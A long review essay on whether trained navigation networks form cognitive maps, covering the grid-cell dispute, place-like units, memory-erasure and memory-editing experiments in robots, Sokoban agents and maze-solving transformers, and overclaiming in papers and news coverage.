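Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim that learning path integration produces grid cells. They used code from the earlier papers to train more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training algorithms and targets. Most learned to locate the simulated rat to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted if just one unit scored high enough. The exact share means little because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, and the settings that worked are more informative.

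Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or simple bell-shaped place cells did not develop grids. Only place cells with a surround produced them, and only if the surround had a very specific form. The earlier papers by Sorscher and colleagues described two bumps of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a "difference of softmaxes", which rescales each bump so that its total over all the place cells is 1. When they trained networks on bumps of equal height, no grids appeared. The formula above explains this, because with a = b and s = 2 the two terms do not cancel at k = 0, so uniform activity is by far the strongest component. Rescaling the bumps makes the terms cancel there.

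Even a suitable ratio of heights seldom worked without the rescaling. In one search of 1,086 runs, a single run did as well as the rescaled version, and two others with the same settings but different random starting weights did not. The spacing of the grids increased with σ, as expected if the target determines it. Each network developed grids of only one spacing, whereas a rat has several groups of grid cells, called modules, each with its own spacing. When the researchers made the target more realistic by giving the place cells varied widths and more than one field each, the networks still tracked the rat accurately but no longer developed grids.

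Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the designers had built the known shape of grid cells into the target. They thought it very unlikely that such networks would have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists hadn't already discovered them.

### The reply and the present state of the dispute

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute a published reply by Sorscher and colleagues. By their account, Sorscher and colleagues treated the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning. They argued that the theory already explained which targets produce grids, that simple bell-shaped place cells can produce grids with the right settings, and that the results were robust to the choice of σ.

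Schaeffer and colleagues replied that every network needs some tuning, and that they were objecting to the claim that grids result from path integration. The theory describes the target and applies equally to networks that receive no information about movement. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained grids from such networks, so the two sides largely agree about the role of the surround. A short summary at the head of the 2023 paper even calls the surround essential, though the paper's highlights mention only path integration and non-negative activity.

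They disagree more sharply about the experiments. The reply included new code that produced square lattices from bell-shaped place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network, similar to Banino's, with 50% dropout. When they removed the dropout or changed the learning rate, the lattices disappeared but the network could still integrate its path. The reply had also shown that grids persist for σ between 11 and 13 cm, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tested the wider range of 8 to 20 cm, they again found that the grids were highly sensitive to σ.

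Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the exchange. They consider the surround a more serious problem than the need for fine-tuning, because simple bell-shaped curves fit real place cells better and don't produce grids in this framework. They don't consider the need for fine-tuning fatal, since the brain could use the required settings.

However, they also think that path integration explains why grid cells' lattices align, which the target can't. The target alone produces lattices in two orientations, 30° apart, but adding path integration lines them all up, as they are within one of a rat's modules. Aligned lattices make it easy to update a position. If the cells in a module share one pattern, shifted by different amounts, a step north always passes activity from one cell to the cell whose pattern lies one step further north, wherever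 the animal is. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for position that must also support path integration. They know of two models, one of their own and one by Schaeffer's group, in which several aligned modules appear as the best solution to requirements of this kind. Path integration is therefore part of the best current explanation of grid cells, but training a network to integrate its path is not enough to produce them.

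### Place-like units without place-cell targets

Two newer models avoid using place cells as the target. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues trained a recurrent network to report its coordinates through a fixed decoder. The decoder first assigns each output unit a centre, the average of all positions on the path weighted by the unit's activity at each position. It then estimates the current position as the average of these centres, weighted by the units' current activity. If two units have centres 1 m and 3 m along a wall and the first is three times as active, the estimate is 1.5 m.

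Training used the rat's true coordinates, a signal identifying which of six environments it was in, and a penalty on high activity. Many output units developed a single compact field like a place cell's. The decoder makes this outcome likely, because a unit active in two opposite corners of a room would have its centre in the middle and would pull the position estimate towards the wrong place whenever it was active.

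Other results are harder to attribute to the decoder. The recurrent units, which feed the output units, responded mainly to the walls of the arena. When the researchers lengthened a familiar arena, the place-like fields stretched and some began to split in two, as in similar experiments with rats. The network developed no grid-like units, although it performed path integration. *eLife*'s editors judged the modelling solid but thought the link to experimental data could be developed further.

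Pettersen and colleagues define a spatial cognitive map as a representation that minimises the sum of the error in encoding location and a penalty for breaking biological constraints. This definition is looser than even Gallistel's, which requires an animal to use the map for planning. Their network has no goals and never chooses a route.

Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent that does choose routes. It had to find an invisible goal in a maze with fixed walls, and it learned from reward alone, without being given its location, but the researchers built in its memory. The agent reduces each camera image to 16 features, which are active only about 2.5% of the time. Each feature has its own row of 71 units. When a feature appears, it activates the start of its row, and the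 activity moves along by one unit per step. The memory therefore records which features the agent has seen recently and how long ago.

Many of these units became active in particular parts of the maze. The built-in delay partly explains this. If a feature is visible from only a few places and the agent usually continues along the same path, a unit 20 steps down the row will tend to be active 20 steps further along that path. Because the agent's paths diverge, units further down the row should have more spread-out fields, and Lin and colleagues found that they did. Learning also contributed, because the 16 features came to respond to more distinct sets of places during training.

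A comparison with LSTM agents suggests that the task doesn't require place-like units. With the sparse features, the sequence agent succeeded in 86% of episodes and an LSTM agent in 56%. With ordinary, dense features, the LSTM agent had the highest success rate, 93%, even though its units had no compact fields.

The researchers also tested whether the sequence agent uses its spatially tuned units. In the layer that reads the memory, they scrambled the output weights of the 32 units whose activity carried the most information about location. The agent's average path grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794, and its success rate fell by 4.9%. Scrambling the output weights of the 32 least informative units did not hurt performance. But information was measured per time step, so a rarely active unit scores low, and scrambling its output would change little whatever it encodes. Comparing units that were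 equally active but differed in how much they revealed about location would be a fairer test.

These units don't give the agent the flexibility of a map. When the researchers moved the goal to another corner of the same maze, the agent needed about 50 million more frames of training.

### From resemblance to mechanism

If the training target specifies a property, finding that property in the trained network only confirms that training worked. This is plainly true of Banino's output units, and a mathematical analysis showed that it is also largely true of grids that come from place cells with a surround. Researchers can check for this by changing the target while keeping the task the same. If the network still does the task but the units disappear, as happened in Schaeffer's experiments, the task didn't require them. Researchers also need to compare the trained network with random networks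 or smoothed noise, because many units in untrained vision networks pass the usual tests for spatial cells.

Even units that the target didn't specify may play no part in the behaviour. Dorrell and Whittington describe work on ordinary recurrent path integrators in which the network could integrate its path without its grid-like units. Other units, active in parallel stripes across the floor, tracked movement, so inferring the mechanism from the resemblance to grid cells would have given the wrong answer. One analysis suggests that such networks split the two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional problems, then build grids from the stripes because the target rewards grids.

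Neuroscientists' evidence for how grid cells support path integration goes beyond the shape of the cells' activity. Hand-designed models of grid cells need a second kind of cell, which combines a grid pattern with a preferred direction of movement and passes activity to grid cells whose pattern is shifted in that direction. Neuroscientists have found such cells, and their estimates of the connections match the predicted shift. Disrupting grid cells in mice also impairs path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no trained network has yet been reported to use this mechanism for path integration.

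Even if one did, the mechanism would explain only how the network tracks its own position, whereas O'Keefe and Nadel's map also has to represent other places.

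## Changing the memory and watching what the agent does

A network with perfect grid cells might still steer by something else. The direct test is to change the agent's memory, leave its surroundings alone, and see whether it goes somewhere different. If it does, the change in memory is the cause, since nothing else differed between the two runs. Decoding can't show this because it reads the memory without altering it.

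### Damage and edits

How much an intervention reveals depends on the kind of change. Suppose an agent in the square corridor has learned that the door between A and B is shut, and an experimenter damages its memory by setting part of its hidden state to zero. If the agent then wanders and misses its goals, it evidently needed those numbers. But they might have encoded the layout, the goal or the agent's position, or they might just have kept the rest of the network in its normal range.

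In an edit, the experimenter changes the memory so that it represents something specific and false, for example that the shut door is between C and D. An agent that navigates by the layout in its memory should then walk north from A into the real door, and set off from D to C by way of A. Damage to the memory can cause any kind of mistake, but it is very unlikely to cause exactly the ones that follow from one false layout. An edit can therefore show what part of a memory represents, as well as whether the agent needs it.

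Silencing the grid-like units in Banino's agent damaged its network. Giving that agent the code for another place edited its goal, but not a representation of the environment's layout. The memory transplant gave a second agent the blind agent's whole memory, so it doesn't show which part of that memory shortened the second agent's path.

### Erasing a robot's memory

Janny and colleagues erased a physical robot's memory at regular intervals during its trips through a building by setting the hidden state of its GRU to zero. Each time, they also redefined the start of the trip and the goal's coordinates, because the robot might otherwise have lost track of where the goal was.

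| Memory erased | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 m of the goal (the standard setting) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |

The robot's top speed was 0.7 m/s, so when its memory was erased every 3 seconds, the memory never covered more than about 2 m of travel. The robot still completed three-quarters of its trips. Janny and colleagues attribute the failures to the robot forgetting which areas it had explored and getting stuck. That is plausible, but the erasure also removed everything else in the memory, including any estimate of the robot's own motion. The success rates are also consistent with sets of only 20 trips, so the difference between erasing every 30 seconds and every 3 seconds would be two trips.

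In the last row of the table, the robot kept its memory all the way to the goal but succeeded only 40% of the time, often failing because it stopped too early. Removing a memory can therefore help, so the size of the effect in a damage experiment doesn't measure how much useful spatial information the memory held.

Janny and colleagues also decoded from the hidden state which parts of a 3 m square around the robot were free, and where the robot would be about six seconds later, with an average error of roughly 0.8 m. The first describes the robot's immediate surroundings, and the second is a short plan. The researchers did not alter either one to test whether the robot would swerve around an obstacle that wasn't there.

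### A maze agent and its ten correlations

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) make a stronger claim about a simulated agent. The agent moves through mazes of 10 × 10 cells, about 30% of them blocked, and sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. Its memory is a GRU with 128 units. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and tries again, and its training score depends on the length of its last successful path. Unlike PointGoal, the task therefore rewards remembering a particular maze. In 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its last paths were close to the shortest possible.

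To compare the memory with behaviour, Li and Liu turned each path into a grey image of 21 × 21 pixels, bright along the path and darker further away. They then used canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for a weighted sum of the hidden state h and a weighted sum of the pixels r that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

ρ = correlation(a · h, b · r)

After finding the best weights a and b, the method finds a second pair of weighted sums uncorrelated with the first pair, then a third, and so on. The correlations within the first ten pairs were all above 0.8.

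The method finds some correlation even in pure noise. With 4,000 independent samples, 128 units and 441 pixels, the first correlation would be about 0.5. The results therefore need to be compared with those from other networks, but the comparisons conflict. Li and Liu report correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but their plot shows high correlations in the first three pairs for a network whose hidden states were mostly random and constrained only to produce the right actions. Producing the right actions may be enough to explain those three correlations.

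More importantly, the images show the agent's path, not the maze. A memory that held only the route the agent was repeating would also correlate with these images, so even ten perfect correlations would not be evidence that the memory contains the maze's layout.

Li and Liu then intervened. They write in their introduction that perturbing the ten strongly correlated dimensions doubles path length and halves success. The experiments they go on to describe use a different measure, the number of steps before the agent settles on a successful route:

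| Hidden state given to the agent | Typical steps until it settles |
|---|---|
| Its own, as usual | 250 |
| One recorded on the best path | 50 |
| The same, with the weakly correlated dimensions randomised | 50 |
| The same, with the strongly correlated dimensions randomised | 250 |

The last result, 250 steps, is the agent's ordinary performance, although Li and Liu describe it as a collapse. Randomising those dimensions cancelled the benefit of the recorded memory and did no further harm. The experiment shows that five to ten of the recorded memory's 128 dimensions are enough to pass on the benefit.

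The third row is a partial control, in which Li and Liu randomised well over a hundred other dimensions and did little damage. However, they didn't match the two changes in size. They chose the critical dimensions by their correlation or, in some cases, because they varied most. The dimensions that vary most make up much of the memory's activity, so randomising them moves the hidden state a long way, which could disrupt the agent whatever they encode. Li and Liu add that they sometimes made the same change to weakly correlated dimensions, but they give no figures. Without a comparison between changes of equal size, the experiment shows that the agent depends on these dimensions, but not that it depends on their spatial content.

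Even with a matched control, the simplest explanation would be that the memory stores a route rather than a map. Each maze has a fixed start and goal, so a memory recorded on the best path needs to contain only that path. Giving the agent the recorded memory and sending it to a new goal would have been more informative.

A follow-up by the same lead author, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), fits this reading. The researchers found that once an agent has adapted to a maze or a simple video game, its hidden state follows the same closed loop on every attempt. When they disturbed the memory or moved the agent, the hidden state soon returned to the loop. They attribute this partly to the task, because an agent that repeats a trip receives the same observations in the same order, and this repetition pulls the memory into a cycle.

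This stability makes editing harder, because the network may undo the edit. Researchers measure the effect by running two copies of the system that differ by a tiny amount δ and averaging the logarithm of the change at each step:

λ = average of log(δ_{t+1} / δ_t)

If λ is negative, the copies grow more alike. In the 2025 maze agent, the most common value was about -0.004, so a small disturbance would halve in roughly 170 steps. In an untrained network, the value was about +0.028, so the same disturbance would double in about 25 steps.

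### Telling a layout from a running total

Position may be equally decodable from an agent that only adds up its moves and from one that has a layout. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, tried to distinguish these mechanisms in small transformers. A transformer keeps separate activity for every word it has read instead of a hidden state, and each of its layers (12 in this case) can use the activity for all earlier words. An experimenter can therefore blank one kind of information about the past and leave the rest intact.

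The models read descriptions of walks on a 4 × 4 grid, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Place names change from grid to grid, so the models can't store a layout in their weights. The researchers trained a foraging model to continue random walks. They trained a second model to produce the shortest path between two places after reading a walk that visited all 16. They made a third model by training the second further on partial random walks.

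In the main test, the foraging model has to complete a loop. After "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH", it should answer "ab". It has to work out that the moves cancel and recall which place it started from. The researchers zeroed the activity for all past direction words at the input to one layer, then ran the remaining layers. The model should fail if it is still adding up moves at that point, but not if it has already attached a position to each place name, because it then no longer needs the directions.

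For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the foraging model scored close to zero when the researchers blanked the directions in an early layer, and 100% when they blanked them at layer 8 or later. A linear decoder's estimate of each place's coordinates also stopped improving at layer 8. For a step out and back, the model recovered completely by layer 2, using a shortcut that looks up the second-to-last place. The shortest-path models recovered only gradually and depended to some extent on the direction words in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep integrating their path and never form a self-sufficient map.

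The score of 100% is the most informative result because it means that whatever the experimenter removed wasn't necessary, whereas a drop in performance often has an unclear cause. The model also had to identify an earlier place and not just its own position, which takes more than a running total, so the result is good evidence of a small layout.

The conclusion about the other models is weaker because they had a different task and might have used the direction words to compose a route even if they also had a layout. The map claim is further complicated because the foraging model never has to find a route to a goal, and the models that do find routes show no sign of the layout. Performance on 5 × 5 grids fits this division. The foraging model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time, but the model trained only on complete walks found 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge to the other.

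The same experiment would not work on a recurrent agent, because it has no separate record of past moves to erase. The nearest equivalent would be to overwrite the agent's running total of its moves and leave the rest of its memory unchanged. An agent that only adds up moves would then keep misjudging its position, while one that also remembers where landmarks are could correct the error at the next landmark it recognises.

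### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The best edits of a recurrent agent's memory come from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner. Their memory is a stack of three LSTM layers laid out like the board, with 32 channels that each hold one number per square. Researchers therefore know which square each number belongs to.

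Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear decoders to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a further option. They then used the decoders' weights to edit the memory. If w is the list of weights for an answer such as "never", and g is the memory at one square, the edit is

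g′ = g + w

The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short and a long way to reach the same result. In one set the two ways are paths for the agent, and in the other they are paths for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short way. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short way and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long way. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar overall size. The table shows the share of levels the agent solved by the long way.

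| Layer edited | Agent's path, decoder weights | Agent's path, random | Box's path, decoder weights | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits redirected the agent surprisingly often, and the rate varied widely from one random list to another. Without this control, a success rate of 30% would have looked like evidence that the edit worked. Edits made with the decoder weights redirected the agent much more often in every layer. These edits specified only the first step of the long way, so the agent had to work out the rest.

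A decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit based on it will work. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made similar edits on hard levels, changing the memory just enough to make the decoder produce the desired output.

| What the decoder predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended |
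|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |

Some edits failed because they would have pushed a box into a dead end. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it worked for any direction that avoided an obvious dead end, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%, but the rate for the agent reached only 20.7%. When they stopped editing, the network usually dropped the inferior plan and formed a better one.

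The group explained part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that 59 of the memory's 96 channels directly represent future moves. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. When they erased the long-term content of these 59 channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the first set is larger, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, and the rate fell by 41.3%. Li and Liu's experiment lacks this kind of control, though the control matches only the number of channels and not the size of the change. Editing the channels for box and agent moves changed the action as intended in 88.1% of cases.

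The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks the squares next to boxes and targets with likely moves.
2. Learned connections extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the extension. These can spread back along the path and cancel it, which leaves room for another route.
4. If two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

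The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, both plans stayed active. They also used their account to improve the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards. When they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, it could solve a 40 × 40 level.

For Sokoban, researchers have located a plan, changed it, and described much of how the network computes it. The connections in step 2 also encode where each move leads, which is part of a model of the environment. But the agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't have to remember where the walls are. Bush and colleagues added walls in the middle of some levels, and the agent's decoded plan changed to avoid them, but they added the walls to the board rather than to the agent's memory. The evidence therefore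 supports the use claim for a plan but doesn't settle the map claim.

### Adding a passage to a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the maze layout represented inside transformers. The models read a list of the passages in a maze of up to 7 × 7 cells, followed by a start and a goal, and write out the path. The two best models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

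To find where a model represents each passage, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. The second model had a single feature for each passage, while the first used two, one specific to the passage and one shared by all passages. To add a passage missing from the maze, the researchers set its feature to the highest value they had seen in normal use. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 examples and counted it as successful if the model's path fitted the altered maze.

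When a passage that didn't exist in the maze was switched on, the model often routed its path through it. Removing passages generally worked less well. In the first model, adding a passage worked in 35% of cases. Removing one never worked, because that model already failed on mazes with an extra passage to remove.

This comes closer to showing a cognitive map than the Sokoban results do, because the edit changes one connection, the model works out the new path itself, and the same feature affects routes in many different mazes. These transformers appear to use something like a cognitive graph, but they receive the graph as a complete list in the prompt and don't have to build it by exploring.

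### Writing a wall into the memory

None of these experiments involves editing a layout that a recurrent agent has learned by exploring. The square corridor can illustrate such an experiment. Its sides are 5 m long, so the full circuit is 20 m, and a trip of d metres one way round is 20 - d metres the other way. The possible door is 3 m north of A, on the way to B. The agent senses only what is within 1 m, and each corner has a recognisable floor texture. It has trained in many other buildings, where it first explored and then had to reach several goals it had not been given in advance. An agent trained for one goal at a time would gain little from storing a layout.

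The experiment has four steps:

1. **Record two histories.** In both, the agent explores the corridor, approaches the door from each side and turns back. In one the door is shut and the agent touches it. In the other it is open, and the experimenter turns the agent round at the same spot. Both histories end in the same place after the same number of steps.
2. **Find the difference.** The experimenter subtracts one final hidden state from the other and averages over many pairs of histories that end in different places. The result is v = average of (h_shut - h_open). The averaging removes whatever depends on where the agent happens to be.
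3. **Write the wall.** The door is now open. The experimenter gives an agent that knows it is open the memory h′ = h_open + v, and sends it on a trip.
4. **Note the first turn.** If the agent goes the long way round, it does so before its sensors could tell it anything about the door.

The first step extends the test by Feng and colleagues, in which only the history of contacts differs. The fourth step matters because the agent could discover that the passage is open, and its memory would then be right to change back. If the edit fades too quickly, as the work on closed loops suggests it might, the experimenter can add v again at every time step until the agent has committed to a route.

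One detour from A to B would prove little, because the edit might only have created the instruction "at A, don't go north". The trips should therefore include new starting points and new goals, such as G, a point 2 m east of A.

| What the edit has changed | A to B | B to A | G to B | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the agent uses | North, 5 m | South, 5 m | West, 7 m | East, 5 m |
| One instruction at A | East, 15 m | South, 5 m | West, then back from A, 17 m | East, 5 m |
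| A link in a layout | East, 15 m | East, 15 m | East, 13 m | East, 5 m |
| The network's general working order | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The second and third trips distinguish an instruction from a layout, because the agent has to take account of the wall from places where it never encountered the wall. The last trip should stay the same, which helps rule out general damage. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) uses the same contrast for an agent with an explicit map of changeable gates, comparing changes that invalidate the chosen route with changes that the agent registers but that don't alter its best decision.

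The controls should match the edit closely. One is a set of random edits with the same length as v. Pure noise might put the network in a state that it never enters normally, so a better source is the difference between two ordinary hidden states, rescaled to the right length. Another is a wall written between C and D by the same procedure. This is a real memory of a wall, equally strong, but it should leave the trip from A to B alone and send an agent from D to C by way of A and B. The effect of the edit is then

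effect = P(predicted turn | wall edit) - P(predicted turn | matched random edit)

If the agent made the predicted turn on 85 of 100 trips after the wall edit and on 30 of 100 after random edits, the effect would be 0.55. This effect should be large for every trip that crosses the false wall and close to zero for the rest. The experimenter should also try the reverse, removing a wall that the agent has actually encountered, because Spies and colleagues found that one kind of edit can work much better than the other.

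Success on all these trips would establish that the agent uses a graph of places, which satisfies Gallistel's definition and Shea's, but not that the graph includes distances. To test for distances, the experimenter could use the same method to make the side from A to B seem 8 m long instead of 5 m. From A to a goal 4 m east of B, the route through B is normally 9 m and the other route is 11 m. After the edit, the route through B would seem to be 12 m, so an agent that uses distances should switch to the other route. On a trip from A to B, it should keep to the direct route, because 8 m is still less than the 15 m the other way round.

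O'Keefe and Nadel's definition also requires the agent to work out where it is. To test this, the experimenter could move the agent to another corner with its sensors off, give it no position readings from then on, and let it feel the floor before it chooses a direction. An agent with only a running total would set off as if it were still at the old corner. An agent with a layout should recognise the new corner by its floor texture and, after the wall edit, still avoid the false wall when starting from that corner.

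A failed edit would be harder to interpret. The memory might represent walls in a form that simple addition can't reproduce, or the edit might have changed only one of several copies of the information. The experimenter could check this by replacing all of h_open with h_shut. If that produced the detours and adding v did not, the agent would have remembered the wall, and the editing method would be at fault.

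## The charge of overclaiming and the answers to it

Researchers overclaim when their wording goes beyond their evidence, for example when they have evidence for the information claim but describe it in words that most readers will take for the map claim. Wijmans and colleagues called their paper *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, but they didn't test whether their agent plans new routes from a stored layout, for example by writing a false wall into its memory. Whether the paper overclaims depends on what "map" means in it, and that meaning changes from page to page.

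### Wording and disclaimers in the blind-agent paper

In a footnote on the first page, Wijmans and colleagues define a map as a spatial representation of the environment that "enables intelligent navigation behavior like taking shortcuts". The paper's title is true in this sense, but the standard is easy to meet. A list of places along a route, with the loops cut out, would meet it, because a second agent could use the list to take a shorter path.

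In the same introduction, they mention "some controversy" over whether ants and bees can form maps. Here "map" must mean something stricter than it does in the footnote, because both sides accept that an ant can keep track of the vector to its nest and run straight home over new ground, which comes close to satisfying the footnote. (One could object that the vector represents the ant's own position and not its environment.) The two sides disagree about whether insects have anything beyond vectors and remembered views.

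The paper's boldest conjecture shifts in a similar way. In the introduction, the researchers suggest that "mapping may be a natural solution" to navigation for animals and machines alike. Near the end, they repeat the suggestion almost word for word but replace "mapping" with "cognitive maps".

The main disclaimer is in Appendix B.1, where Wijmans and colleagues concede that their findings "do not fully cover" O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map. That wording understates the gap, because the blind agent never has to work out where it is. The appendix also counts grid cells as part of the definition, although neuroscientists discovered them more than 25 years after O'Keefe and Nadel's book. Wijmans and colleagues say that they make no mechanistic claim about how the network stores the information.

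A few pages later, in Appendix C.4, they write that the main text "found evidence that they build cognitive maps". The two appendices are consistent only if "cognitive maps" now has the broader sense used by Tolman and Gallistel. They mention that sense in Appendix B.1, but add that it is itself under debate.

Some of the paper's claims are too strong however "map" is defined. The abstract offers "an explanation" for the success of navigation networks that have no mapping module, and the closing section says that the results provide one, because such networks "in fact learn to build map-like internal representations". But the near-perfect agents whose success was surprising had cameras, and the paper's only experiment on a sighted agent was inconclusive. The review of related work is more careful. There the researchers say that they "begin to explain" how these agents work, and that the story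 is "a bit nuanced". The abstract doesn't mention that the explanation is untested for most of the agents it is supposed to cover.

Wijmans and colleagues use "may be" to mark their claim that mapping is a natural solution to navigation as a conjecture, but the evidence for it is thin. They support it with convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently evolve the same structure, as vertebrates and jellyfish did with eyes. Biologists can recognise this because they have examined both kinds of eye. The comparison with agents concerns similar mechanisms, but the researchers make no claim in their appendix about their agent's mechanism. They also suspect that maps emerge only when a task has no easier solution, and that their agent's lack of sight made the task hard enough. If so, mapping may be natural only for navigators in the blind agent's unusual position.

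### From the paper to the news

The qualifications became fewer as the result spread. In Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023), a university news story, Wijmans says, "Mammals build maps, insects build maps, and now AI agents build maps." He omits the controversy over insects and the special definition of "map", but he does hedge when he says that "perhaps" mapping is the natural solution to navigation.

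The story also cites the complete failure of agents without memory as a sign that mental maps arise naturally when an agent learns to find its way. But an agent might need memory for much simpler reasons, such as noticing that it has just hit a wall or recalling which way it turned there.

Weights & Biases' *Meta Researchers Investigate Internal Maps for Navigation*, a short news item on the software company's site, says the researchers "prove" that simple LSTMs can form internal maps. The closest phrase in the paper by Wijmans and colleagues is "existence proof", which they put in quotation marks.

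Researchers drop qualifications too. Bono and colleagues, who trained a sighted agent with the help of blind ones, describe cognitive maps as representations that emerge from interaction with the environment even in blind agents, biological or artificial. They cite Wijmans and colleagues for the artificial agents and, for the biological ones, the 1987 paper on the Bug algorithm, a rule for robots that doesn't involve a map.

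### Stronger wording in a 2025 paper

Li and Liu, who correlated a maze agent's memory with its paths, make bolder claims with fewer disclaimers. They conclude in their abstract that interaction with the environment is "sufficient for the spontaneous emergence of compact, embodied world models". In the first sentence of their introduction, they define a world model as a representation that predicts how the environment will change in response to the agent's actions.

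In their main experiments, the researchers compare the memory with images of paths and alter the memory to see how soon the agent settles on a route. These experiments don't measure prediction. A test closer to their definition would check whether the memory of an agent that has explored the maze already contains information about the cells its next step forward will reveal. The agent sees only 3 × 3 cells at a time, so each step forward brings three new cells into view.

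Li and Liu warn that short paths and high success rates don't automatically show "deep understanding", and that correlation doesn't prove that the memory drives the agent's decisions. They then treat their interventions as having settled both matters. The limitations they list at the end (the small grids, the single type of network and the number of trials) all concern how far the result generalises. They don't consider that the memory may hold only the route the agent is repeating. The disclaimers in the blind-agent paper are more useful because they concern what the result means.

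### Names that assume the answer

Criticism of this kind of wording is much older than either paper. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about AI researchers who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it carries out part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later used his phrase "wishful mnemonics" for one of the fallacies in how people think about AI.

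Li and Liu come close to McDermott's own example. They write that if changing certain dimensions of the memory disrupts the agent's behaviour, this confirms a "deep embodied understanding". If "G0034" replaces that phrase, their finding is that a memory recorded on the best path speeds up the agent, and that scrambling five to ten of the memory's dimensions cancels the benefit. Few readers would think of understanding if they read the result this way.

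The complaint applies less well to the word "map" in the blind-agent paper. Wijmans and colleagues used a standard LSTM rather than building a component and labelling it a map, and they called the contents of the LSTM's memory a map only after a long series of experiments.

The charge of overclaiming applies better to the names of the measurements. The paper calls the second agent's average distance from the first agent's path "Free Space Inference", and its measure of how much of the first agent's detours the second agent leaves out "Excursion Removal". But a second agent with an empty memory scores 0.21 m on excursion removal, although it has no record of any excursion to remove. A plain name such as "difference between paths" would have left open what causes the difference.

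We can also apply McDermott's test to the memory as a whole by calling it G0034 instead of a "map". An agent that starts with another agent's G0034 takes shorter paths, and a decoder can draw a rough floor plan from G0034. Most readers would conclude that G0034 holds useful information about the earlier trip and perhaps about its surroundings. The case is stronger for the feature that Spies and colleagues switched on to add a passage to a maze. Even if that feature had a meaningless name, a reader would have good reason to think that it represents a passage. Under this test, words like "map" are acceptable only if the evidence justifies them.

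### Who reads the map

Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, criticise the cognitive map as an explanation of what brains do. They mention Banino's grid-cell network as an example of AI research that builds on ideas from neuroscience. They don't discuss the blind-agent paper, but much of their argument applies to it.

Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't include a cake among its ingredients, not even a small one. Guest and Martin think that many explanations of navigation break this rule. A map is useful only to someone who can read it, find their own position on it and choose a route, which are most of the abilities the explanation was supposed to account for. An explanation that adds a reader inside the head must also explain how that reader navigates, and so on without end.

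Guest and Martin also object to inferring a representation from a correlation. The temperature and dampness of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, so a scientist could estimate the weather by measuring the brick, but that doesn't mean the brick represents the weather. Guest and Martin say that when scientists find a map by correlating brain activity with features of an experiment, the scientists are the ones who create and read the map. On this view, calling the correlation a map leaves it unexplained.

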